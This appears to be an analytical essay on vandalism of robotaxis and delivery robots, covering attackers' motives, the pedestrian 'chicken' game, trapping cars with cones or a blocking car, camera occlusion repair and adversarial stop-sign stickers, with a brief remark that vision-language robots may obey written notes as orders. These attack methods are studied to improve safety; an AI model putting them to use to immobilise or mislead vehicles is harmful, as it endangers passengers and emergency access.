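Surveillance has the best-documented basis of the grievances that people have linked to these attacks. In April 2025, two months before the fires, 404 Media (2025) reported that the Los Angeles police had obtained footage from a Waymo to investigate a hit-and-run that did not involve the Waymo. It has also reported, based on internal emails, that Serve gave the same police department footage from its delivery robots.

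Some people who obstruct robotaxis give surveillance as a reason. In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns for public transport, encouraged people to stop the cars with traffic cones. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), the group called the cars "a surveillance nightmare" and accused them of blocking buses and emergency vehicles. After the June 2025 protests, an organiser who gave her name as Anne told Gazetteer SF (*The robotaxis are scared*) that the cars were "drones on the ground". But Anne was explaining other people's attacks, and nothing suggests that she had spoken to the people who set the fires.

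The evidence about the protesters' views on surveillance is second-hand. The New Republic reports that some protesters called Waymos "spy cars". Hawkins describes a theory among critics that protesters destroyed the cars because they feared the footage would identify them. That fear would be reasonable, and it could explain setting fire to the cars, which destroys the cameras, but it doesn't explain smashing side windows or slashing tyres, which leaves a camera on the roof intact.

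In Meersbrook, the part of Sheffield where the woman tipped over the robot, many residents complained about cameras without attacking anything. Victoria Billingham, a mother there, told the Sheffield Tribune, "I hate having all those cameras around my children." Lisa Johnson of Starship replied that the cameras mostly capture feet and knees, and that the company does not share footage with partners such as Uber Eats. The vandals' slogan didn't mention cameras. They may have shared Billingham's worry or simply wanted the robots gone.

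### Anger at technology companies

An activist at the Los Angeles protests told the New York Times that people were wrecking the cars partly because of the "tech industry's close ties to the Trump administration". SiliconANGLE's *After cars destroyed in protests, Waymo suspends operations in parts of LA* (2025) quotes this remark and reports that someone had sprayed "Ppl over profit" on one of the burning cars. These are probably the closest things to an explanation from the scene, but the activist was speaking for others, and whoever sprayed the slogan may not have lit the fire.

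The New Republic reports that Google donated $1 million to Donald Trump's inauguration, that its chief executive attended, and that the company has held federal contracts, directly or through third parties, in an industry that also works for ICE. A protester who knew this could see a Waymo as the nearest property of a company helping the other side. *Defacing the map* describes a 1982 theory by Fisher and Baron that would explain why the protester might then damage the car. The theory holds that people who feel unfairly treated damage property to even the score, and prefer property that stands for the unfair arrangement. Fisher and Baron had public property in mind, and a robotaxi is privately owned, though it operates on public streets.

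Other comments were about whether the damage mattered. Samuel Sinyangwe, a racial justice organiser, contrasted outrage over "a robot car" with indifference to people whom police had shot with rubber bullets. Bandura would call this an advantageous comparison, though it came from an onlooker rather than an attacker. It could make burning a Waymo seem minor even to someone with no grievance against the company. The New Republic similarly suggests that blocking a road with robotaxis inconveniences Google's executives and spares ordinary people, who need their cars for work. A protester who reasoned this way would be choosing robotaxis for both practical and political reasons.

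### Lost work and the comparison with the Luddites

Workers have stated their fear of losing work most clearly through lawful protest. *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that unions rallied in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in October 2026, and that several groups told a transportation committee about the economic and safety risks of self-driving cars. Residents of Meersbrook also objected that delivery robots would take jobs. Johnson answered that demand for small deliveries had grown beyond what shops could fairly pay people to make. Jim Freeman, a resident, thought that a business unable to pay its couriers properly should accept less profit.

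Observers have mostly had to infer this motive for the attackers. SiliconANGLE suggests that the Los Angeles fires may have been the first violence against AI's effect on the job market. "Ppl over profit" is consistent with that, but it could as easily refer to rents or to Google's government contracts. In Denver the only clue is a car registration. Ouellette found that a story about robots displacing workers did not make people more willing to harm a robot, which counts against job loss as a general cause. This is weaker evidence about drivers, because reading about other people's jobs is very different from losing half your own fares.

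The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in organised raids mainly between 1811 and 1816, left much better evidence of what they wanted. *Violence against robots*, an encyclopedia article, includes them in its history of such attacks. The Luddites sent employers letters with demands about wages and working practices, often in the name of the mythical Ned Ludd, and in many places they spared the machines of employers who paid the accepted rates. This selectivity is the strongest evidence of their motive, because people who merely hated machines or enjoyed smashing them would have had no reason to spare any.

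No similar pattern is known in attacks on robotaxis or delivery robots. Safe Street Rebel resembles the Luddites in its organisation and public aims, and it timed its 2023 campaign to a vote on expanding robotaxi services, but its tactic of placing traffic cones on bonnets doesn't damage the cars. The Sheffield vandals did make a demand that Starship could meet. Retail Gazette's *Starship Technologies delivery robots pulled from Sheffield after five-month trial* reports that the robots have since left the city. Starship said the pilot had ended and that it was reviewing the results before deciding whether to return, so the vandalism may not have caused the withdrawal.

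### A security robot among tents

In 2017 the San Francisco SPCA, an animal charity, used a Knightscope K5 patrol robot around its premises, where homeless people had put up tents. Critics accused the charity of using the robot to drive the homeless people away, while the charity said it wanted to prevent crime. Slashdot's *Should We Be Allowed To Kick Robots?*, quoting a Wired article, describes how "angry protestors" covered a K5 with a tarpaulin, pushed it over and smeared it with barbecue sauce.

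If the attackers were people whom the robot was pushing out of a place to sleep, theirs is the most direct grievance in the three cases. They would have been objecting to what this particular robot was doing to them, and covering it and knocking it over would have stopped it. But the attackers seem to have left no public statement, and reporters disagree about who they were. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* attributes the attack to residents of the city. Calling the attackers "protestors" assumes they had a cause, whereas a resident might just have found the robot irritating or funny, and the use of barbecue sauce is compatible with either explanation.

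A few months earlier, a drunk man had attacked another K5 in a car park in Mountain View. Both robots were the same model, so the design can't explain why one attack looks like a protest and the other like a drunken outburst. *Robot Vandalism* is therefore right to consider where a robot is working and what people around it are arguing about.

People can resent a robot for taking up space even when it doesn't cost them a place to sleep. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, uses the term "robot privilege" to describe how people routinely step aside or wait for robots, while the robots rarely do the same for them. The robots ask people to let them pass but stay silent in front of dogs, parcels and other robots. This could explain why some people see a delivery robot as an intruder. However, the study observed people making way, so it is evidence of a possible grievance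 but doesn't show that the grievance led to attacks.

### hitchBOT and meaning without a stated motive

The Canadian researchers Frauke Zeller and David Harris Smith built hitchBOT to find out whether strangers would give a lift to a robot that could not travel by itself. In the summer of 2015 it passed through Boston and New York and reached Philadelphia around 1 August. Someone there destroyed and beheaded it near Elfreth's Alley. The robot didn't do a job that a person might have wanted, patrol an area or earn money for a large company, so none of the grievances above explains the attack well.

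The attacker left no known manifesto. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a YouTube personality who had given the robot a lift said he had surveillance video of the attack, but reporters couldn't confirm this. Smith called the destruction "kind of a random act" and said that he and Zeller were not very interested in finding out who had done it, which removed one chance of learning the motive.

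People gave hitchBOT's destruction a meaning afterwards. The Liberty Line (2026), a blog that asks readers to support an "Anti-Clanker Movement", wrote that Philadelphia had tried to warn everyone with hitchBOT. Billy Penn (2026) places the robot in a local tradition of destroying nice things, including street poles after a Super Bowl win and a hot-air balloon from 1793. Billy Penn's explanation has nothing to do with automation, but it assumes that Philadelphians are unusually destructive. However, Avride, whose robots deliver for Uber Eats in Philadelphia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the city had not seen "an exceptional level" of vandalism, though the article gives no figures to support this.

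Gach (2026), in *Shirtless Man Starts Butlerian Jihad Against Waymo In East Hollywood*, likewise jokingly named a July 2026 attack on a Waymo after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* records the time and the street corner, but nothing to indicate that the man was targeting anything beyond that car.

Defenders of the political reading can reply that an attack may have political meaning even if the attacker never explains it. The New Republic concedes that "nobody really knows why Waymos were vandalized", but argues that you don't need to know a protester's motives to see what a robotaxi stands for. That argument is right about how the public understands an attack. Images of the burning cars became a symbol of the protests regardless of what the arsonists were thinking, and they may have given later attackers an idea that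 the first ones never had.

The New Republic also observes that people seldom volunteer explanations for their crimes, so the lack of a manifesto is weak evidence against a political motive. But someone who burned a car for fun would keep just as quiet, so the case for a political motive has to rest on other evidence, such as the choice of target.

The reply also leaves unanswered why people attack, which an operator or a city would want to know. If surveillance drives people to attack robotaxis, refusing to hand footage to the police without a court order should reduce the attacks. If people attack for fun and commentators add the politics later, that policy wouldn't stop the attacks, though it might be worth having for other reasons. *Robot Vandalism* makes a good case that researchers should stop ruling out political motives in advance, but its three examples don't show how common such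 motives are. Los Angeles supports the political reading fairly well, San Francisco somewhat less, and hitchBOT hardly at all.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could learn a good deal by interviewing offenders, as Nomura's team did with the children in Osaka. They would need to ask an open question first, because an adult who hears the interviewer say "surveillance" may adopt it as a respectable excuse. Bandura's account of moral justification is a reason to be wary of unprompted answers too. Actions taken before the attack are harder to invent afterwards. For example, the Meersbrook woman's talk of civil disobedience would be much more convincing if she had already written to her councillor about the robots.

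| Main reason for attacks | What interviews and court files would show | What the pattern of targets would show |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance against the machine or its owner | Earlier complaints, posts or messages about the company | Attackers pass over similar property, and attacks fall when the company changes the practice |
| Convenience during unrest | Little interest in the company | People also damage scooters, bins and ordinary cars nearby |
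| Fun or status | Friends present, filming or dares | Attacks follow nights out and crowds more than company decisions |
| Rage or drunkenness | A quarrel, intoxication or no clear account | Whatever is nearest |

Several rows could apply to the same person. A man might dislike Google, have had four beers and want to impress his friends. A study that made him choose a single motive would oversimplify his reasons.

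Court records are a limited source on motive, because prosecutors have to prove what someone did but usually don't have to prove a political reason for it. The San Francisco charges give the hour and street of each attack but no motive. The alleged repetition suggests that the man was choosing Waymos, but not why. Justice Department (2026) describes a man who received 37 months in prison for throwing rocks and burning debris at highway police during the Los Angeles protest on 8 June 2025, when a police vehicle also burned. His plea agreement sets out his actions that evening. A similar document for someone who burned a Waymo would be most useful if it included messages from before the fire.

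Most attackers never appear in court, partly because companies such as Serve seldom try to identify them. The offenders researchers could find would therefore include a disproportionate number of people who caused expensive damage or attacked repeatedly.

Civil cases might reveal more about motive, since lawyers can question defendants under oath. Waymo sued two alleged vandals in San Francisco in 2024, according to The Independent. One was already in prison, and the court documents listed no lawyer for him.

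## How stopping for people makes a vehicle easy to trap

A robotaxi is an easy target, whatever the attacker's motive, because its software restricts how it may move near people. Anyone willing to stand close enough can hold the car and its passengers in place, whereas a taxi driver who sees someone running at the car can drive off.

### Why the car stays still

A robotaxi usually waits for a pedestrian much as it waits for a parked lorry, until its planner finds a clear path. Many vehicles also have a cruder safeguard. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) describes a low-level system that stops the vehicle whenever lidar detects an obstruction within a short distance. Both mechanisms work the same way regardless of who the person is or why they are standing there.

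The minimal risk condition, the stable state for a car that can't safely continue, comes from a standard by SAE International, an engineering body. Developers specify the roads, weather and other circumstances in which a car may drive itself, which the standard calls its operational design domain. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical steps when a car can't operate safely within that domain: it slows down, pulls over, stops and turns on its hazard lights. The idea is that a stationary car is less likely to hit anything. This makes sense when a sensor fails in heavy rain, but it assumes that everyone nearby can cope with a stopped car and that nobody wanted the car to stop.

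A person can trap a self-driving car by standing in front of it, but the car can drive off once they leave. If someone instead puts an object on the car or covers a sensor, the software may have no usable view of the road, and the car may stay stopped after they leave, until a worker comes to clear it.

A remote worker could in principle tell the car to creep away from an attacker, but company policy can rule this out. When passengers under attack in San Francisco called Waymo in January 2026, the company told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*. The software also prevents passengers from moving into the driver's seat and taking over.

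### The crossing game

Years before most people had seen a robotaxi, Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, predicted that pedestrians would take advantage of self-driving cars' caution. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on others' choices. Its model adapts the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In his own summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he notes that a good way to win is to be a sociopath who prefers death to losing, but a car that always brakes cannot use that strategy.

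In Millard-Ball's model of a crossing, a pedestrian gave way to a car with a human driver but crossed in front of a self-driving car, which waited, according to UC Santa Cruz.

In simplified form, a person steps out when

B > pC

where B is the gain from crossing now, p is the chance that the car does not yield and C is the cost of being hit. For illustration, let B = 1 and C = 10,000, so that being hit is 10,000 times as bad as crossing now is good.

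| Chance the car does not yield (p) | Expected cost of stepping out (pC) | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | Waits |
| 0.0001 | 1 | Could go either way |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | Steps out |

The person's decision reverses between the top row and the bottom one only because the car has become a hundred times more reliable. Millard-Ball points out that pedestrians today tend to give way even where they have priority, because any driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere.

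The prediction depends on people being able to tell which cars drive themselves, as The Drive notes. Suppose they can't, and p is 0.001 for human drivers and 0.00001 for automated cars. If one car in ten has a human driver, the average p is 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.00001, or 0.000109. The expected loss from stepping out is then 1.09, slightly more than the gain, so the person still waits. A small minority of human drivers could protect all the automated cars, but only if the cars looked alike. Waymo's cars have conspicuous roof sensors, so pedestrians in San Francisco can exploit them even while most of the traffic still has human drivers.

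The car must also have room to brake. A fast car will hit a person who steps out two metres in front of it, however cautiously it is programmed. Millard-Ball limits his claim to streets where speeds and sight lines leave enough braking distance.

Enforcement adds another cost. If q is the chance of being penalised and F is the size of the penalty, the person steps out when

B > pC + qF

With the very safe car, pC is only 0.1, so qF has to exceed 0.9 to keep the person on the kerb. A fine of 100 times the gain would do this if the authorities penalised more than about one offence in 111. If they penalised only one in 1,000, the fine would have to exceed 900 times the gain. Someone furious with robotaxis may gain much more from stopping one than a commuter gains from crossing early. If B is 50 for that person, the fine of 100 deters them only if the chance of paying it is at least about even.

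Trapping a self-driving car is even safer than crossing in front of one. A pedestrian who steps out runs some risk that the car will fail to brake. Once it has stopped, its software keeps it from moving while the person is there, so staying another minute adds almost no risk of being hit, and the only deterrent is the possible penalty.

Most of the people in Millard-Ball's model are trying to save time rather than acting out of hostility. He also imagines children playing basketball on residential streets because the cars will wait. He suggests that cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement, or welcome the change and give more streets to pedestrians. In one of his scenarios, described by Scientific American, the law makes pedestrians who break the rules mainly liable for accidents. In another, people keep driving themselves because pedestrians still yield to human drivers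 and a self-driving car would take too long.

Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied drivers and pedestrians at crossings without traffic lights and found that their behaviour did not match the Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. This is a reason to distrust precise predictions from game-theoretic models, but the simple inequality depends only on people becoming bolder as the danger falls.

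### What people do in front of driverless cars

*Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) describes people griefing a car that seemed to be driverless. The researchers drove the car on public roads with its driver hidden. They recorded behaviour ranging from playful to aggressive, in what they believed was the first public footage of people griefing automated vehicles. The hidden driver could have moved the car at any time, so people were responding to how it looked rather than to any limit in its software. The paper describes several examples but doesn't estimate how often they happened. It also proposes untested design principles for dealing with griefing, which the researchers call speculative and offer to start discussion.

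Camara and Fox cite a 2017 questionnaire and a 2019 video analysis as further evidence that pedestrians may take advantage of automated vehicles once they understand that the vehicles yield. Questionnaire answers show what people expect to do, which may be bolder or more polite than what they do in front of a moving car. If every pedestrian stepped in front of it, a car on a busy street would never move forward, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

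*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested a small self-driving vehicle that did not always give way. Twenty-seven volunteers each walked across its path 20 times. When the two were on course to collide, the software chose between full speed and half speed every half second. It chose partly at random, following a model called Sequential Chicken, in which each side becomes more likely to yield as they get closer but is never certain to. Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the recorded conflicts and the vehicle in 43 per cent. A vehicle programmed always to yield would presumably have gone first much less often, though the researchers didn't test one.

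A safety operator sat in the vehicle and could cut its power by releasing a handle. The operator made three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. The participants involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Three incidents are few, and volunteers in a laboratory may be more playful than commuters. Still, these participants' accounts match the crossing game's assumption that a guaranteed stop makes people bolder.

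Soni and Fox also estimated how much participants wanted to avoid a collision. Their model fitted best when avoiding a collision or near miss was worth about three seconds of a participant's time, which would be absurdly low on a real road. But the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, less than half a mile an hour, and participants had to take tiny steps to match it. Many probably thought it couldn't hurt them. Camara and Fox report that in earlier virtual reality experiments, where a simulated car could hit the participant, people behaved as if avoiding a collision was worth almost unlimited time. The methods differed in other ways too, but the contrast is what we would expect if people push in when they feel safe.

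There is less evidence about drivers who bully automated cars. The worry dates back to at least 2016, when The Observer ran a headline, which Moore and colleagues cite, saying that the first self-driving cars would be unmarked so that other drivers wouldn't try to bully them. A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi can count on it to brake, just as a pedestrian can, and also has the protection of a car. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often drivers do this on purpose. The robotaxis' cameras must record many such cases, but the footage alone wouldn't always show whether a driver was bullying the car or just driving badly.

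### Cones on bonnets in San Francisco

Safe Street Rebel's July 2023 campaign publicly demonstrated this weakness. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a TikTok video in which the group showed how to disable Waymo and Cruise cars by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet.

A traffic cone marks ground that a car shouldn't enter. A robotaxi may be able to steer around a cone on the road, but a cone on its bonnet moves with it. A human driver would get out and remove the cone. A robotaxi has nobody to do that, so a protester can spend a few seconds placing a cone and immobilise the car until an employee or a helpful passer-by arrives. The protester doesn't have to stay, as someone blocking the road by standing in it would.

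The tactic was cheap, and it illustrated the group's point that the cars couldn't handle a simple street problem. But a car with a cone on its bonnet can also block buses and emergency vehicles if it has stopped in a traffic lane, which was the group's own complaint about the cars. The cones didn't prevent the expansion the group opposed. California's regulator approved more driverless service by Cruise, and San Francisco applied for a rehearing in September 2023.

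### Six minutes in a locked car

Doug Fulop, a technology worker, was riding home through San Francisco with two other passengers in January 2026 when a man crossed in front of their Waymo, turned back and began screaming. According to The Star, which carried a New York Times report, the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. Fulop thought the man was extremely angry rather than drunk or on drugs.

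The passengers called the emergency services and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them they would be all right with the doors locked. But Fulop believed the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting one window instead of alternating between them, and Fulop didn't think it was safe to run. After about six minutes, bystanders cheering the attacker on distracted him enough that he moved away from the car, and it drove off. Police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supports Fulop's account.

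Katherine Barna, a Waymo spokesperson, called the incident a "rare occurrence" and said support staff had stayed on the phone throughout. Waymo had given a similar response to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, after an earlier case, and noted that it was then providing about 100,000 rides a week. Incidents that are rare per ride can still become fairly common as a service grows. Waymo's cars made 15 million trips in 2025, so something that happens once in a million trips would have happened about 15 times that year. The company hasn't published the actual rate.

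A worse attack followed on 9 May. Two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson in the city's Marina District, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). One gripped the bumper, and the car stayed still while they smashed its windows and climbed on it. Watson asked remote support to move the car, but support declined. He reported a possible cut from the glass, sought therapy and said he had feared for his life. Waymo's response to a trapped passenger had not changed in the four months since the attack on Fulop.

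Other passengers have come to less harm. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes a man who pulled a knife beside a car waiting at a traffic light, waved it about, shrugged and walked off. In *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024), Robert Moreno said in February 2024 that he had panicked when someone tried to cover his car's sensors. Before the attacks on Fulop and Watson, Gazetteer SF found no report of anyone violently assaulting or robbing a robotaxi passenger.

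### Eggs and cones in Denver

The man in Denver trapped a Waymo with his own car and several cones rather than by standing in the road. According to Tangermann, he stopped it by pulling his Toyota Corolla in front of it, then placed cones around it because the software treats them as marking a no-go zone. He could then throw eggs from the street or from his driver's seat.

A Waymo investigator reported seven of the roughly 30 attacks to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), which quotes press reports. Accounts of the cleaning cost differ. Stumpf's "up to $2,000" could be the price per car, while Tangermann gives roughly $2,000 as the total. The total seems more likely, since the cleaning involved washing off eggs. Over 30 attacks, that is about $67 each, not counting fares lost while the cars were out of service.

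Prosecutors consider the case a civil matter, but they are still collecting evidence of damage and working with the city's lawyers to find another legal way to stop him. In terms of the crossing game, Waymo's cameras had raised the chance of catching him, since police had photographs of the man and knew which company leased out his car. But they had not identified him, and without a charge the criminal penalty was zero. The expected criminal penalty was therefore also zero, however likely he was to be caught, so better cameras alone wouldn't have deterred him.

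A human driver boxed in by cones could get out and move them, or drive over them. If Waymo programmed its robotaxis to drive over cones, they would be harder to trap but more likely to drive into a hole that road workers had marked with cones.

### When the stop itself does harm

Tandon and colleagues argue that stopping is a poor universal fallback even when nobody is attacking the car. Their clearest example is a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, that stopped in the road near the scene of a mass shooting in 2026 and obstructed an ambulance crew. Emergency workers had to steer it out of the way. A safety measure based on collisions would count this as a success because the car hadn't hit anything.

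The paper lists 11 incidents. About ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. Several cars pulled over as a precaution during a storm in Austin and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. A food-delivery robot in Hollywood delayed a fire engine. The researchers attribute such cases to weaknesses in perception, planning or control, and conclude that cars need to understand the people around them, especially police officers and firefighters giving instructions.

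These examples show that stopping can do harm, but not how often it does. Tandon and colleagues describe their sample as small, and they don't report the number of trips or how many stops prevented an injury. In at least two of the 11 incidents, the problem was that cars didn't stop readily enough. In one, cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines, and in another, a car drove away from police officers who had pulled it over. The evidence better supports the researchers' narrower claim, that a car should consider where it stops and whom it blocks, than a general preference for moving.

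None of the incidents involved someone deliberately exploiting the car, so they don't show whether the proposed remedies would work against people who try. Under controlled conditions, one system that Tandon and colleagues describe recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 per cent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. If a car obeyed such gestures, a police officer could wave it past an ambulance, but a prankster in a high-visibility jacket might also be able to wave it into a dead end. The researchers recommend that cars estimate whether the person giving an instruction has the authority to do so. This would help, but nobody has shown that a car can do it reliably when people are trying to fool it.

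### Yielding or escaping

Fulop thinks Waymo should intervene when a hostile person threatens passengers, and he avoids its cars at night because the company won't. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety, told Gazetteer SF that a human driver is "the captain of the ship" as well as the person steering it. A driver can decide to drive onto the kerb or flee. Koopman argues that when a company removes the driver, it also removes the person responsible for whatever else happens on board.

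The main argument against escaping is that the software would sometimes mistake harmless people for attackers. People also approach a car because they are drunk, lost or injured, or because they think it is their ride. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that attackers trap a car on one trip in a million, that each trip involves ten harmless close encounters, and that the software mistakes one harmless encounter in 10,000 for an attack. In a million trips, there would be one real attack and 1,000 false alarms. Because attacks are so rare, even very accurate software would mostly escape from innocent people.

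In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged the victim along underneath it. Tandon and colleagues use the case as an example of a harmful stop, because the victim ended up pinned under a tyre. But their table also records the dragging, which is a reason to keep a car still until somebody knows where everyone is.

A car could also discourage people from blocking it by occasionally refusing to yield. Camara and Fox show that this solves the freezing robot problem in theory, since even a small chance of a collision makes pedestrians more careful. In the earlier example, the car would have to refuse to yield to slightly more than one person in 10,000. If Waymo's cars met one person in the road per mile, under this policy they would drive at about 400 people in their 4 million miles each week, including some who had tripped. Camara and Fox call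 deliberate collisions undesirable and unethical, and have instead looked at milder deterrents, such as coming uncomfortably close to people. They say the legal status of even these is unclear.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that review the law in Britain, have asked whether a self-driving car should ever edge through a crowd. Their first consultation on automated vehicles received 178 responses. According to *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019), by the road-safety charity IAM RoadSmart, most of those who answered this question thought that a car should never edge through pedestrians if this might injure someone, while a few thought that cars would struggle to make progress without "some small but credible threat". The charity doubted that the cars could detect everybody in a dense crowd. A car edging past an attacker might, for example,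 injure a child it had failed to detect behind the attacker's legs.

Some passengers who have been trapped still prefer a car without a driver. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of Amina Green's Waymo and harassed her while the car waited for them to move. She felt "like a sitting duck", but still thought Waymo was safer than a ride-hailing service, where some drivers had watched videos at the wheel or made her uncomfortable. In Los Angeles, five men on electric bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They left after about five minutes. He thought a driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet, and he was reassured that the cameras were recording.

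Neither Green nor Sorman-Nilsson had attackers break into the car, so their experiences are of little help in understanding what Watson went through. They do show that having a driver doesn't always protect a passenger. According to Waymo's own data, its cars have 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than average human drivers have over the same distance. A passenger could reasonably accept a small chance of being trapped in exchange for a lower chance of a serious crash, though it would be better not to have to choose.

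A narrower rule might help in some attacks. Waymo's refusal applied to anyone standing nearby, but a person at a side window doesn't necessarily block the road ahead. Fulop's attacker spent part of the six minutes at the windows, so the car may at times have been able to pull away without driving at him. Moving would still be dangerous if he were leaning on the car or had a foot near a wheel. The rule would not have helped Green, whose harassers were in front, and probably would not have helped Watson while a man was holding the bumper.

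A person could make that judgement remotely, but current systems aren't set up for it. According to Tandon and colleagues, one robotaxi company told American lawmakers that its remote workers only advise the software and do not "control, steer, or drive" the vehicles. Koopman doubts that a call-centre worker could understand an attack quickly enough to drive the car out of it. He suggests that a small team of crisis specialists with full control might do better if the connection held. A taxi driver who runs over someone's foot while fleeing an attack is accountable for it, but Koopman doesn't think the industry is ready to say who would be accountable if a remote specialist did the same.

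## Blocked cameras and false signs

People can also stop or mislead a machine by interfering with what its sensors receive, rather than by damaging it or blocking its path. For example, spray paint on a camera lens can leave a robotaxi with an incomplete picture of the street. Its planning software may then work correctly and still choose a path that doesn't suit the actual street.

Covering a sensor blocks part of the view, while altering a sign or an object causes the software to mislabel something in plain view. Written words can also mislead robots guided by a vision-language model, which processes images and text together and can output a plan of action. Such a robot may read a note correctly but treat it as an order.

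### Repairing a blocked image

Cameras are the easiest sensors to attack. They sit on the outside of the vehicle, and blocking one takes no special knowledge or equipment, as Choudhry and Das (2026) point out in *REVIVE*. Dirt, water and scratches are also common causes of a blocked camera, according to *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a set of driving images that simulates all three. Cars therefore have to cope with blocked cameras even where nobody is hostile.

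REVIVE is a program that tries to repair the image from a partly blocked camera before the car's software looks for objects in it. Choudhry and Das developed it with 5,000 ordinary driving images, digitally covering 10 to 30 per cent of each. First, a neural network detects whether something is covering the lens, and was right 97 per cent of the time. A second network, which was right 99 per cent of the time, classifies the pattern as scattered specks, a central patch, a band from the top, a band from the bottom or a patch over a particular area. A third network locates the covered pixels.

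The restoration method depends on the pattern. A filter smooths over scattered specks using the pixels around them. The image generator Stable Diffusion fills larger patches with plausible content. If a clean image of the same scene is available, the program can copy the missing pixels from it. Finally, a check either passes the repaired image on or rejects it and warns the rest of the car's software.

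Choudhry and Das tested the repairs by running an object detector on 500 pairs of clean and covered images. They measured recall, the share of the objects it should find that it does find:

recall = objects found / (objects found + objects missed)

The 2,295 objects that the detector reported in the clean images served as the ground truth. In the covered images, it found 1,346 of them and missed 949, or about two in five. Recall averaged over the images was 0.588.

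| Image given to the detector | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Covered, with no repair | 0.588 |
| Pixels copied from an aligned clean image | 0.967 |
| The same, with the clean image 2 pixels out of line | 0.802 |
| The same, 20 pixels out of line | 0.595 |
| Pixels copied from a mismatched image | 0.586 |
| Gap filled by LaMa, a simpler fill-in program | 0.667 |
| Gap filled by Stable Diffusion (400 larger patches only) | 0.339 |
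| REVIVE's choice of filter or Stable Diffusion, unchecked | 0.304 |
| The same, with the check | 0.608 |

The 0.967 is an upper limit, as Choudhry and Das acknowledge. They made each covered image from a clean one, then copied the missing pixels back from the original. A moving car has no clean image of the present moment to copy from. A stationary car could use one from a few seconds earlier, but that image would leave out anyone who had walked up since, including whoever painted over the camera.

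Filling in the missing pixels with an image generator is more dangerous, because it can paint empty road where a child is standing or add a car that isn't there. After Stable Diffusion repaired the images, the detector reported 1,169 objects, and 566 of them had no match in the clean images. The detector also found a smaller share of the real objects than it did with no repair, which suggests that the generator spoiled some that had still been visible. A convincing repair hides the fact that information is missing, which a black patch would show. Each repair took about 8.6 seconds, in which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 115 metres.

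The check doubled recall from 0.304 to 0.608, mostly by rejecting repairs. It accepted about a quarter of them, and Choudhry and Das scored the rest as if the car had used the covered image. Recall was only 0.02 higher than when attempting no repairs.

Even that small gain depended on a clean image, which a car wouldn't have. The check used it to reject any repair that lowered recall, so the result could not fall below 0.588. Choudhry and Das leave to future research a check that works without a clean image. LaMa, applied to every pattern with no check, did better than the whole system, so REVIVE's main new idea, matching the repair to the pattern, has not yet been shown to help.

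The tests also used digital paint, whereas real paint can be wet, smeared or partly transparent. Nobody has yet tested REVIVE on vandalised cameras. For now, the first three stages look more useful than the fourth, since a car that detects which part of its view is missing can slow down or rely on other sensors.

### Altered road signs

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues carried out the best-known attack on road signs, fooling image-recognition software with patterns stuck on stop signs. Their work showed a weakness in the software, but not how a car sold to the public would respond.

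Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the 2018 method and two later ones on four recent car models. On the roof of a car park, they drove past altered stop signs and speed-limit signs at 5 miles an hour and recorded whether each car still displayed the sign to its driver. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed every time. The other two, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, worked in all three runs. The success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar software.

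Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars stored a sign once they had recognised it. When the researchers showed these cars a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, the cars still kept it stored until they had passed the spot. Stickers meant to hide a sign therefore have to work every time the camera could recognise it.

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability s each time the camera looks, and the car looks n times. If the looks are independent, a sign stays hidden with probability

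sⁿ

whereas a false sign registers at least once with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Stickers that hide a sign 90 per cent of the time on each look would keep it hidden for all ten looks only about 35 per cent of the time. A false sign that works 10 per cent of the time on each look would register at least once in ten looks about 65 per cent of the time. Successive looks at the same sign are not really independent, so these numbers only illustrate why it is easier to add a sign than to hide one.

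Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, because the one car without it resisted every attack. The only car the stickers fooled had memory. All four were ordinary cars with a person at the wheel, so the results may not carry over to robotaxis.

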